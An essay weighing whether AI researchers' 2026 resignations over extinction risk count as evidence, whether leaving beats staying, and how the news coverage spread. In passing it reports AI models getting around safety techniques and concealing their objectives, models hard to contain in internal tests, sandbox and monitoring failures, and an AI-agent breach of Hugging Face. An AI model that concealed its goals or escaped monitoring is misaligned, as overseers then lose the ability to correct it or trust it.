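The selection may start much earlier, when people decide where to work. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has spent much of his career trying to build AGI, at first accepted the story of Jacob Coxon as an alarmed programmer. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) then argued that Coxon had been worried about AI before he worked at a lab. Coxon was a fellow in 2021 at Newspeak House, a London college for people interested in politics and technology. The next year he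 reportedly received a scholarship from a foundation linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good it can and counts AI among the greatest dangers. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation in the same movement, has long advised people to take jobs at the labs and change them from within.

Goertzel admits that the exact size of the scholarship is online gossip, and neither a fellowship nor a grant proves what Coxon believed at the time. Coxon says he became frightened only towards the end, so he may have arrived with just a general concern. But if Goertzel is even partly right, Coxon's fear is weaker evidence than that of someone who arrived as a sceptic.

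The same problem affects his colleagues, because Anthropic attracts people who take extinction seriously and so will sometimes employ people who resign over it. Lambert thinks that many employees of the labs, especially at Anthropic, are out of touch and work with "a religious energy" that distorts their forecasts. Marcus doubts that their technical skill helps them much in understanding the wider world. Ball, a science writer, regrets that so many people assume the builders of a technology must understand its dangers best. He cites the linguist Emily Bender, who has criticised how journalists decide who counts as an expert.

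More people share the concern than the three who left, but it is hard to say how many. The July letter is a poor guide, because only about 4% of the three main labs' staff signed it, and they could do so without believing the warnings of extinction. Lambert thinks a substantial group at the labs holds views like Coxon's, but he is not sure it is a majority. An anonymous survey of every employee would be much more informative than another resignation.

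### A worked example

Some simple arithmetic shows how much a resignation might count as evidence. All the numbers here are illustrative, because nobody knows the true ones.

In a hypothetical workforce of 5,000, each employee has a 0.1% chance of resigning with a public warning over a few months if the danger is high. If the danger is low, the chance is 0.02%, since some people will still be mistaken or unusually anxious. If employees decide independently, the probability of at least one such resignation is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is each person's chance and n is the number of employees. That comes to 99.3% if the danger is high and 63.2% if it is low.

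The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Here it is 99.3 percent divided by 63.2 percent, or about 1.6. Each employee is five times as likely to resign when the danger is high, but in a workforce this large somebody will probably resign either way.

The new odds of a belief are its old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. With a ratio of 1.6, someone who began with a 10% probability that the danger is high, or odds of 1 to 9, would move to odds of 1.6 to 9, which is about 15%.

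Suppose that three senior colleagues who remain at the lab publicly agree with the person who resigned. Each has an 80% chance of doing so if the danger is high and a 40% chance if it is low, so each statement has a likelihood ratio of 2. If they reached their views independently, the ratios multiply to 8. But colleagues at one lab read the same internal reports and argue with the same people. In the extreme case, the other two would always agree when the first one did, and the combined ratio would still be 2.

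| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | A 10% belief becomes |
|---|---|---|
| At least one resignation | 1.6 | 15% |
| The resignation and three colleagues who think alike | 3.1 | 26% |
| The resignation and three independent colleagues | 12.6 | 58% |

Real colleagues fall between the last two rows, probably closer to the row for colleagues who think alike. Even 26% may be too high, because the first colleague may also share the leaver's outlook, and senior people who disagree may have kept quiet. If a lab hires people who would warn of extinction however great or small the real danger is, the ratio falls to 1 and their warnings are not evidence either way.

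The number of resignations also matters, and it can count for or against high danger depending on the assumptions. On the original assumptions, the expected number of resignations is five if the danger is high and one if it is low. Exactly three would then have a likelihood ratio of about 2.3 in favor of high danger. But if the chance of resigning under low danger were 0.04% instead of 0.02%, the expected number under low danger would be two, and the ratio would fall to about 0.8. Three resignations would then be slight evidence against high danger, because high danger would be expected to produce five.

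### Sincerity, inside knowledge and truth

A resignation might show that the person who leaves is sincere, that insiders know facts outsiders lack, or that the warning is true. The evidence for sincerity is strong. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares, and Hubinger made an admission that must have embarrassed his employer. Marcus and Lambert both reject the forecast but accept that the fear is real. Even Goertzel, who suspects a publicity campaign, finds Coxon's fear "heartfelt".

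The evidence that those who resigned know something the public doesn't is weaker. Axios wrote that it would be reckless to ignore people who see models before the public does, but conceded that their warnings are "impossible to validate". Insiders sometimes learn important things first, as OpenAI's staff did in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack. But the three who left revealed little that was not already public.

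Anthropic's published findings about its current models were fairly reassuring. In its August risk report, it judged there was a low risk that the models it covered would cause a catastrophe by acting against human intentions, according to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*. It reasoned in part that those models probably could not undermine oversight in secret. That reassurance will weaken as models improve. In the prospectus, Anthropic said that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". The insiders' main advantage is probably an early look at the next model, from which they can learn more about the pace of progress than about where it will end.

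The resignations are weakest as evidence that the warning is true. Marcus complains that he has never seen a careful explanation of how a superintelligent machine with a motive to take over would kill every human. A common reply is that a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess computer without being able to predict its moves. But a machine that won a contest with humans might still have neither the means nor a reason to kill them all.

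Marcus's objection is much weaker against a loss of control, which need not kill anyone. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Christiano's agreement is more valuable than another colleague's because he does not work for Anthropic, but he is not a complete outsider, since he once led alignment research at OpenAI.

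## Whether leaving does more good than staying

Joe Benton and Evan Hubinger, his former manager at Anthropic, have much the same fears, but Benton left for METR and Hubinger stayed. Benton wrote that Hubinger means what he says about the risk of extinction. He also described the choice safety researchers at the labs face. If they stop, less conscientious people may take their place, and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm.

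Leaving could reduce the danger by withdrawing skill from the company, giving the person more freedom to speak, strengthening the organisations that check the labs from outside, and perhaps prompting colleagues to act. It could also increase the danger, because it leaves fewer cautious people inside, ends the person's access to unreleased models, and opens a job that someone less worried may fill. Which effect is larger depends a good deal on what the person did at the lab.

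| Possible effect of leaving | Capabilities researcher (Coxon) | Safety staff (Benton, Engels) |
|---|---|---|
| Slows the company | Yes, but very little for one person | Only if their work was helping it release models sooner |
| Frees the person to speak | Yes | Yes, and they know more about the safeguards |
| Strengthens outside oversight | Only if he takes such a job | Yes, both went to METR |
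| Prompts colleagues to act | Possibly | Possibly |
| Leaves fewer cautious people inside | Slightly | Yes, and in the jobs where caution matters most |
| Ends access to unreleased models | Yes, at little cost to safety work | Yes, though METR can regain some of it |
| Opens the job to a replacement | Cancels most of the slowdown | Harmful if the replacement cares less or is less able |

### Skill and replacement

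Coxon's job was to make models more capable, so his departure should slow that work at Anthropic, but only by a tiny amount. Suppose a lab has 500 capabilities researchers who all contribute equally. If one leaves, the rest need about 18 more hours to finish a year's work, or less if the lab soon hires a replacement. If 100 left together and the lab could not replace them, the same work would take about three months longer, which is roughly the wait in Amodei's proposed speed limit. Real researchers differ widely in what they contribute, and AI agents now do part of the work, so these numbers are only a rough guide to scale.

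Yair Halberstadt, a writer on the forum LessWrong, argues in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!* (2026) that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have enough talented applicants to replace almost anyone. He expects whoever takes a worried researcher's safety job to be just as good but not to care about extinction. His case for staying also depends on the replacement not caring, because someone who cared equally would do the same safety work and staying would add nothing. That assumption is doubtful at Anthropic, because the company attracts people who take extinction seriously.

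Some critics go further and argue that safety staff speed the labs up. Much of their work is prosaic alignment, which improves the training and testing methods that labs already use. A model must behave reasonably well before a company can sell it, so this work may bring models to market sooner without solving the problem of superintelligence. It may also prevent visible failures that would persuade people to stop. Halberstadt also presents the reply that the same methods might let people safely use AI a generation or two more advanced than they otherwise could, and that this AI could help with alignment research. He considers this a good debate for independent researchers, but thinks it gives nobody a reason to turn down a safety job that someone else will do anyway.

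OpenAI has already lost many of its most worried people once. In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team working on the control of superintelligence, left, and the company disbanded the team. Leike complained publicly that safety had come second to products. OpenAI kept growing, and two years later Coxon found that many people there had not absorbed the stakes. The earlier departures may have contributed to this, but they may also have been an early sign that the company was already changing in that way. The field also kept Leike's skill, since he went to work on alignment at Anthropic.

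### David Robinson's three and a half years

David Robinson tried for three and a half years to make OpenAI safer from the inside. He led the drafting of its Preparedness Framework, the rules OpenAI uses to judge how dangerous a model is and what protection it needs. He also oversaw the writing of safety reports for 12 launches, according to *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*, an AFP article in Japan Today. On 3 October he explained in The Atlantic why he had quit.

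Robinson wrote that AI firms are not "nearly careful enough", as quoted in The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He blamed the way his colleagues work rather than the colleagues themselves, whom he called smart and hard-working. Under its practice of "iterative deployment", OpenAI releases a system, looks for problems and improves the guardrails. In Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), Robinson calls this trial and error, which "guarantees periodic failures", and warns that the failures grow as systems become more capable.

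Robinson wants the labs to work more like nuclear plants and airlines, with several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. If three safeguards each fail once in a hundred times, and their failures are independent, all three will fail together only once in a million times. But the failures may not be independent, because staff who are rushing towards a launch may configure the sandbox badly, neglect the monitoring and skim the review. In July, OpenAI's sandbox and its monitoring both failed. Robinson therefore sees a more basic problem than a missing safeguard, a diagnosis he repeated to Simon (2026) in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*.

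OpenAI replied mostly by describing safeguards. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a spokesperson listed tighter security in research and testing, more work with outside testers and better live monitoring. The company also said it was making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. These measures would add some of the layers Robinson asked for, but they don't address his main complaint, that people have too little time between launches.

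Someone wrote the company's safety rules and still could not get the care he thought it needed, which is good evidence that influence from inside has limits. But Constantin noted that in the same week, OpenAI shelved the launch of a new version of Astra because the model had failed the company's own safety tests. Employees had to design and run those tests and report an unwelcome result. If every worried employee had followed Coxon out in September, OpenAI might have released the model.

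### The three dismissals

The value of staying also depends on what staff can do with what they learn. By 1 October OpenAI had confirmed that it had parted ways with three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, over the handling of sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. The three denied mishandling information in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies on 8 October, and the company defended its decision the next day.

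OpenAI accused the three safety researchers it fired of a "breach of trust". The company said that an investigation had found they broke clear policies, and that the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press). It gave no details of what they had shared.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, though he said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and according to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

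Outsiders cannot tell which account is right while OpenAI withholds the details. Both could be partly true, because a researcher can break a confidentiality policy while doing what he believes is his job. But even if OpenAI's account is right, its staff have now learned that a mistake in sharing safety information can get them fired. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the three wrote that former colleagues had become "afraid to speak" in ways that had been a normal part of the work until the week before.

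Benton and Engels will also find their new jobs at METR harder if employees become more guarded, because METR learns much of what it knows from employees who answer its questions. The letter urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

### What people may say, before and after

Confidentiality agreements usually still apply after an employee resigns, and trade secret law also protects training methods and unreleased plans. Federal law lets a person disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. Beyond that, a former employee can safely offer opinions and describe the general mood, which is most of what Coxon did.

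*Good people refuse to do bad things* (Antonin, 2026) compares Coxon with Frances Haugen, the Facebook employee whose company's internal research the Wall Street Journal revealed in 2021. Antonin sees both as engineers who looked at what their employers were doing and refused to go along. But Haugen took documents with her, including slides in which Facebook admitted that it made some girls' body image worse. Legislators could confront the company with those documents, whereas Coxon gave them only his own account.

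In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had told departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms after the report. Coxon has since criticised the company harshly while holding its shares, which suggests that the change was real. Unvested shares still give employees a reason to delay leaving. Coxon gave his up, but someone with a larger grant and a family to support might not.

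Ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report illegal activity, but racing to build superintelligence is legal. Current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this point in a June 2024 open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly addresses this. It protects certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report internally.

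But the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Benton's job was probably covered, if he worked in California, but Coxon's job in pretraining probably was not. The protection also applies only to reports made to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act, so it does not cover an employee who goes to a newspaper or to METR.

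Anthropic's staff hardly needed to resign to warn of extinction. Hubinger kept his job after publicly agreeing with Coxon, and his reply was more informative about the state of the research than any of Coxon's posts. A current employee seems less likely, though, to write that neither company is acting responsibly.

Employees who speak out after leaving can expect attacks. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) describes long threads on X that claim to expose former employees and others who warn about AI, and argues that industry insiders and political groups have promoted this campaign. These threads may also discourage researchers who are still deciding whether to speak.

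### Bengio's call to leave

On 8 October Bengio wrote an open letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work, arguing that anyone who truly prioritises safety should now leave the frontier companies. He did not judge people who stay, and he granted that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. But he thinks the companies' safety work does not slow the race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of releasing the next model.

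Bengio based his case partly on the executives' conduct. A week earlier he had briefed the UN Security Council on the recent AI incidents, and Altman and Amodei had given speeches very similar to his. Altman told the council, "We have a choice in front of us." Bengio answered that the heads of the labs do not act as if they believe they have a choice.

He also quoted Coxon's description in TIME of colleagues who accept that the race is happening, put their heads down and try to make their own work as safe as they can. This is reasonable for each of them individually, but if everyone who is frightened reasons this way, the labs keep all the staff they need to continue, and the belief that the race cannot stop helps to keep it going.

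Bengio wants these people to join organisations like his LawZero, which he said lacks "time, and people like you". He was recruiting as well as advising, though someone who believes in a safer approach would naturally want help with it. His advice has a larger problem, because he does not expect enough regulation to arrive in time. If he is right and the labs carry on, LawZero would have to produce trustworthy advanced AI before the labs lose control of theirs, and it would have far less money than they do, even with the billions he hopes to raise.

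METR can reduce the danger without winning that race, by finding one serious flaw that a lab has missed or by showing legislators that outside checks work. An experienced researcher probably also makes more difference there than in a large lab's safety department, so the departures of Benton and Engels may well have helped safety more at METR than they hurt it at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Coxon had no such job to go to, and the good his departure did depends mainly on who listened to him.

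### Whether others will follow

Employees can overrule a lab's leaders if many of them threaten to resign at once. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, whom it had just dismissed, and he was back within days. The employees were defending a popular chief executive and, in many cases, the value of their own shares, so they might not take the same risk to slow AI development.

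Halberstadt's advice to people taking safety jobs builds on this kind of power. It is to state publicly, before they start, what would make them resign, and to coordinate with colleagues if the company does it. For example, a researcher might promise to leave if the company uses a model that has failed its monitoring tests to train the next one. The company then knows in advance that it would lose the researcher by doing so, and the researcher finds it harder to relax the condition gradually.

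Nothing that organised followed Coxon's resignation. On 5 October, New York Magazine published interviews with eight former employees of three labs, so a worried colleague could at least see that Coxon was not alone. Their reasons can explain why people leave, but readers would also need to hear from equally frightened people who stayed to compare what each group achieved.

*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, published by Axios on 24 November, reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. According to Axios, both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and these stronger models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others thought training should stop. OpenAI responded that new safety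 requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

The resignations may have made these employees more willing to talk, but the models themselves seem reason enough for their fear. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic pointed out that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Internal-only use would also make staying more valuable, because outsiders would depend on employees and embedded evaluators for almost everything they knew about the most dangerous systems, and a former employee's knowledge would be out of date within a few months.

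### A general pause or a careful leader

Much of the disagreement is over whether a general pause is achievable. The blogger Scott Alexander coined the name SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness") for the view that safety-minded companies must stop and their safety-minded employees must quit, whatever everyone else does. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) would prefer a global pause lasting decades, which he calls Plan A, but he wants to keep a fallback, Plan C, in case the race continues.

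Under Plan C, the careful companies get as far ahead as they can. Just before superintelligence, they pause together for as long as their lead over the nearest careless company lasts, and spend that time on alignment research with the help of their very advanced models. They then release the best-aligned system they can, at the last moment before the others catch up. Alexander calls this dangerous but finds it hard to think of anything better if no pause comes in time. He objects that resigning sacrifices this fallback for a tiny improvement in the chance of Plan A, or none.

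Whether Coxon's departure helped therefore depends on which plan the world ends up with. If a pause is possible, slowing Anthropic does little harm, and his warning may bring the pause closer. If a pause is not possible, he slightly reduced the lead of the company he considers the most responsible. Where safety researchers are most useful also depends on the plan. A pause would need outsiders who can verify that companies comply, while Plan C would need the strongest possible alignment teams inside the leading labs.

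Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum and has long admired Alexander, replied in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that Plan C is wiser in tone than the nationalist case for American dominance in AI but works in almost the same way. In both, he argues, a group that considers itself the good guys builds the dangerous technology first. Buterin has only medium confidence in his own argument, and thinks anyone more confident than that about where AI is going is "totally crazy".

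In *Three Points About AI Safety*, Decker (2026) defends the careful leader on economic grounds, arguing that monitoring and delays are expensive and that a company can afford them only if it has a lead and some market power. He also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, so he sees less reason for drastic action. Mechanize, an AI start-up that was hiring at the time, sponsored the post, though Decker promises that his views are independent.

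Plan C fails if the leading company refuses to stop when the plan requires it to, and Alexander lists ensuring that it will stop as one of the things the plan needs. Anthropic has told investors that it will not slow down alone, and it would be under enormous commercial pressure at that point. Employees who had agreed beforehand to walk out together might be the strongest check on the company, so the case for staying is stronger for people who are prepared to leave.

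### Evidence that would decide it

The labs could supply much of the missing evidence by publishing how many people work on safety, what share of computing power they get, and how long their jobs stay vacant. If Anthropic replaced Benton within weeks with someone equally able and equally worried, it lost very little when he moved to METR. If his old team shrank or moved to product work, the loss was greater. Comparing labs with one another would be less useful, because a careless company tends to lose its safety staff, and the departures would then look like the cause of the carelessness. Following the same team before and after an unexpected departure would be better.

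The case for leaving becomes stronger if METR sees models before their release, has to redact less, and finds something that makes a company delay a training run. It would be stronger still if evaluators who came from the labs found flaws that others had missed. Supporting the case for staying would take similar records from inside the companies, showing how often safety staff objected to a launch and how often the company changed its plans as a result. For the cancelled version of Astra, OpenAI could publish who raised the alarm and how close the company came to going ahead.

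Some evidence about whether employees are afraid to speak should come without the labs' help. From 2027, SB 53 requires California's attorney general to publish an annual summary of reports from protected employees. A low number of reports could mean that little is wrong or that employees are afraid to report, so the summary would be most useful alongside an anonymous survey asking employees which is true.

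## How the departures shaped news coverage and politics

Jacob Coxon's posts reached far more people than the best-known earlier warnings from researchers leaving AI companies. Within eight days, news coverage had expanded from one resignation to several, although the others had left before he did.

### How one resignation became several

Coxon posted at about 8 p.m. Eastern time on Tuesday 8 September, judging by the post's identifying number. Evan Hubinger replied about 83 minutes later. AFP had published a report by 7:13 the next morning, according to the timestamp on BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). The report described one researcher who had quit and a colleague who agreed with him.

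Within half an hour, Raw Story's *AI whistleblowers sound blaring alarm for end-of-decade doom* (2026) called the three Anthropic researchers Axios had counted whistleblowers, though Hubinger had kept his job. After interviewing Coxon that Wednesday, Axios described him as "one of now several people" who had seen AI's peak capabilities and were warning about them. The description was accurate, but a hurried reader could easily have thought that several people had resigned.

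Interviews kept the story in the news. On Wednesday afternoon, TIME published Booth's (2026) interview with Coxon, *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*. In CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns*, he said that AI development did not look very different from "Terminator". By Friday, reporters were also looking for other experts. Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* quoted security specialists who argued that the incidents already on record called for tighter oversight rather than panic.

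The effect of Coxon's post is clearest in Joe Benton's case. Benton announced his departure on 2 September, six days before Coxon did, but the known news reports about him start on 11 September, the day he published his essay. Mehta reported the departure as news on 12 September, when it was two weeks old, in *Joe Benton Quits Anthropic Safety Team, Warns AI Race Could Pose ‘Extinction-Level Risks’*. Benton's essay got only about 180 likes on Substack, so most people who heard of him probably did so through the press.

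Reporters covering Benton's departure on 2 September had no prediction of extinction to report, because he did not publish his warning about human survival until 11 September.

Alex Turner's departure from Google DeepMind also received further coverage. He had explained it on 15 July in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, the essay about the company's Pentagon deal, and discussed his reasons again in August for The Cognitive Revolution's *AI in the AM* (2026). Novara Media mentioned him in September, after Coxon's posts.

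Josh Engels posted his explanation on 12 September, and Bilal Chughtai posted his on 14 September. TIME published its cover story, *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026), on 15 September. The magazine said in its introduction that Coxon's resignation had put AI safety in the spotlight, and asked whether companies and governments could agree to act. The same day, Brumfiel (2026) told NPR's audience that fears of AI wiping out humanity had surged over the past week, in *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat*.

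In its interview with Bengio on 16 September, AFP referred to "workers" who had resigned "in recent weeks". Both details were correct by then, but the increase since 8 September was in the number of people publicly explaining why they had left.

The count kept rising. On 19 September, *Ο 27χρονος Τζέικομπ Κόξον που εγκατέλειψε την Anthropic πετώντας «βόμβες»* (Nikitas, 2026) grouped Coxon with nine other scientists who had resigned and warned about AI. Only Benton and Engels are known to have done both in the same weeks as Coxon, so at least seven of the nine must have left earlier or given a different kind of warning.

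Reporters had begun turning to Coxon when a lab had bad news. On 17 September OpenAI disclosed six new instances of "concerning or unexpected" behaviour by its models, and PBS News had him on to discuss his concerns in *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026). The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, logged his resignation in its monitor of AI incidents. The entry, *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks*, classes it as a "hazard", meaning that nobody has been harmed but harm is plausible, and includes an AI-written explanation for that label.

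### The size of the audience

Views of Coxon's first post rose quickly, so the reported count depends on the date. Axios reported more than 115 million on Wednesday 9 September, and Fortune reported more than 150 million on Thursday afternoon. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) reported 159 million that evening, and another 41 million for Hubinger's reply. The figures for the earlier resignations come from *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

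| Post | Date of post | Views on X | Date of count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon | 8 September 2026 | Over 115 million | 9 September |
| Jacob Coxon | 8 September 2026 | Over 150 million | 10 September, afternoon |
| Jacob Coxon | 8 September 2026 | 159 million | 10 September, evening |
| Evan Hubinger (reply) | 8 September 2026 | 41 million | 10 September, evening |
| Jan Leike | May 2024 | 6.1 million | Not given |
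| Mrinank Sharma | February 2026 | About 1 million | After 48 hours |

Coxon's post had roughly 160 times as many views as Sharma's. The comparison is fair because Newton's figure for Coxon, like the one for Sharma, dates from about two days after the post. Coxon's total was also 26 times Leike's, although Leike's may have had more than two years to grow. The reply from Hubinger, who had not resigned, had nearly seven times as many views as Leike's post.

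These figures count views, which X records when a post appears on someone's screen. One user can account for several views, and many will have scrolled past without reading. Lichtenberg blurs the difference between views and accounts when he writes of "over 100 million accounts".

At least 115 million of the post's 159 million views came by the end of Wednesday, so whatever made it spread was already in place on Tuesday night or happened within about a day afterward.

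### The earlier warnings

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks of AI. He told the New York Times that he had once thought general AI was decades away but no longer did. There is no comparable view count for that interview, but his warning remained a reference point for years. Leike and Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI a year later. Lichtenberg counts Coxon's resignation as at least the fifth notable exit or mass statement about safety since 2023, including the July 2026 letter.

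The closest precedent is February 2026, when reporters told almost the same story, though nothing on the scale of September followed. CNN described "a wave of artificial intelligence researchers and executives" who were raising the alarm as they left. Axios led a newsletter with warnings from AI insiders, and quoted Hieu Pham, who still worked at OpenAI, as writing that he finally felt "the existential threat that AI is posing".

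Coxon's post differs more in wording from Leike's than Lichtenberg suggests by calling the two "nearly identical". Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, wrote that "the world is in peril", but CNN found his letter cryptic and noted that he did not say why he was leaving. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) reported that his worries included bioterrorism, and that he said his team constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. Neither man told readers, as Coxon did, that the people building AI thought it could kill them by the end of the decade. People can understand Coxon's warning without knowing the industry, and anyone can repeat it in a sentence.

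Hinton had spoken almost as plainly in 2023, when he put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%, so the wording cannot be the whole explanation either.

### Why this warning spread

The July breach of Hugging Face may help explain the timing. In February, a break-in by AI agents at another company was still mostly hypothetical, but by September it had happened. The Associated Press report carried by PBS News linked the resignation to the summer's breakouts, and AFP mentioned the unauthorised hacks in its first story. Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, points out that Hubinger had issued similar warnings for years, including in a 2022 talk, and that AI "felt less serious then".

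Benton got little attention when he announced his departure on 2 September, although the breach was already widely known. METR and Redwood Research had published their findings a week earlier. The breach may have prepared people to take a warning seriously, but something else must have set off the reaction.

In the six days between Benton's announcement and Coxon's, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and its leaders and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, openly spoke of artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Over the following weekend OpenAI published worried blog posts, including one in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the world was unprepared. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) therefore presented Coxon's message as the latest in a series of increasingly dire warnings from within the industry.

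Support from serving staff also came early enough to affect the coverage. Newton says Coxon's post made little impression on him at first because others had left Anthropic over safety before. He calls Hubinger's agreement a striking "signal boost". Mink (2026), in *An Anthropic exit becomes an extinction debate*, thought Hubinger's figure of more than 10% was the line being repeated across the internet. Hubinger was harder to dismiss as disgruntled than someone who had quit, because he was still in charge of the work.

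However, Hubinger was replying to Coxon, and many of the reply's 41 million views must have come from people already following the argument. Coxon's post may have been spreading fast before Hubinger replied. Only X's figures for the first few hours could show whether views of Coxon's post sped up after the reply.

Lichtenberg puts more weight on data centres. He cites tracking by Heatmap, Echelon Insights and Gallup that found American opinion turned against them in February and March 2026, around the time Sharma resigned. By September, 64% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity prices. Gallup and the Economist/YouGov poll both found that at least 71% opposed having a data centre in their own area. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had welcomed the industry, moved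 to pause or restrict construction over the summer. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* also reported nationwide protests in July.

This explains why an American audience in September might have been readier than one in 2023 to believe the worst of AI companies. It does less to explain the subject they took up, because people mostly oppose data centres over electricity prices and other local costs, and Coxon mentioned neither. AFP's report on the first morning included plenty of background, such as Anthropic's planned share sale and the July letter, but didn't mention data centres. Electricity bills in Texas also don't explain why newspapers in Greece, India and Singapore covered the story. The backlash was as strong on 2 September as on the 8th.

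The chief executives' calls for a slowdown came too late to explain the post's reach. Dario Amodei published his essay on 12 September, two days after Newton counted 159 million views, and the other executives were responding to him. Their calls probably explain part of the second week's coverage. Without them, TIME would still have had an alarmed former employee to write about, but much less reason to ask whether companies could agree to act.

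### Availability cascades

People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein used it to explain how societies come to fear particular risks. In what they call an availability cascade, someone expresses a belief, others repeat it, and it seems more plausible the more often people hear it. This leads more people to repeat it, even if nobody has found new evidence.

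In a related model, the information cascade, this can happen even when everyone is sensible. Suppose a warning is equally likely to be right or wrong, and each person has a private hunch about it that is correct two times in three. People give their verdicts in public, one after another. If the first two endorse the warning, a third person whose own hunch is against it still has two hunches in favour and one against, which makes the warning 67% likely to be right. The third person therefore endorses it too, and so does everyone after that, whatever their own hunches, so a thousand endorsements contain no more information than the first two. If the warning is wrong, there is a one-in-nine chance that the first two people will both endorse it and everyone else will follow.

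The September coverage had some features of a cascade. Raw Story repeated Axios's reporting, newspapers on several continents ran the same AFP text, and departures that had attracted little notice became news once they fitted a story people already knew. But reporters who judged the first warning important would also have looked for other departures, so the pattern does not show that anyone stopped thinking for themselves.

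Lichtenberg rightly adds that a cascade can amplify a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is no reason to believe him more or less than Sharma or Hinton. The theory also doesn't explain well why the cascade started here. The trigger can be nearly arbitrary, such as which large accounts happen to share a post first, but it may have been less so in this case because Coxon had arranged an interview with the Wall Street Journal in advance.

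The effects of the breach, the data-centre backlash and the news about Astra cannot be fully separated, because all three were in place on 8 September and there was only one such post. Searches for Coxon's name by county or state could help. Interest should have been highest in places with disputes over a data centre if that backlash mattered most, and similar everywhere if the breach did.

### What the public already believed

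Most Americans already thought AI might end humanity before Coxon warned of it. In an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 adults for Yahoo News, 53% said this was somewhat or very likely, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The survey took place nine months before the Hugging Face breach, and before opinion turned against data centres. Of the respondents who had used chatbots, 85% found them at least somewhat helpful. Many people seem to have held this fear without doing much about it.

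On 16 September, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported a higher figure. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, wrote about a Politico poll with a similar result, and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds saw a moderate risk. These may all be the same survey. The difference between 53% and 63% may reflect the wording of the questions rather than Coxon's effect, since people agree more readily that there is a moderate risk of something than that it is likely. Concern is even easier to admit to, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival.

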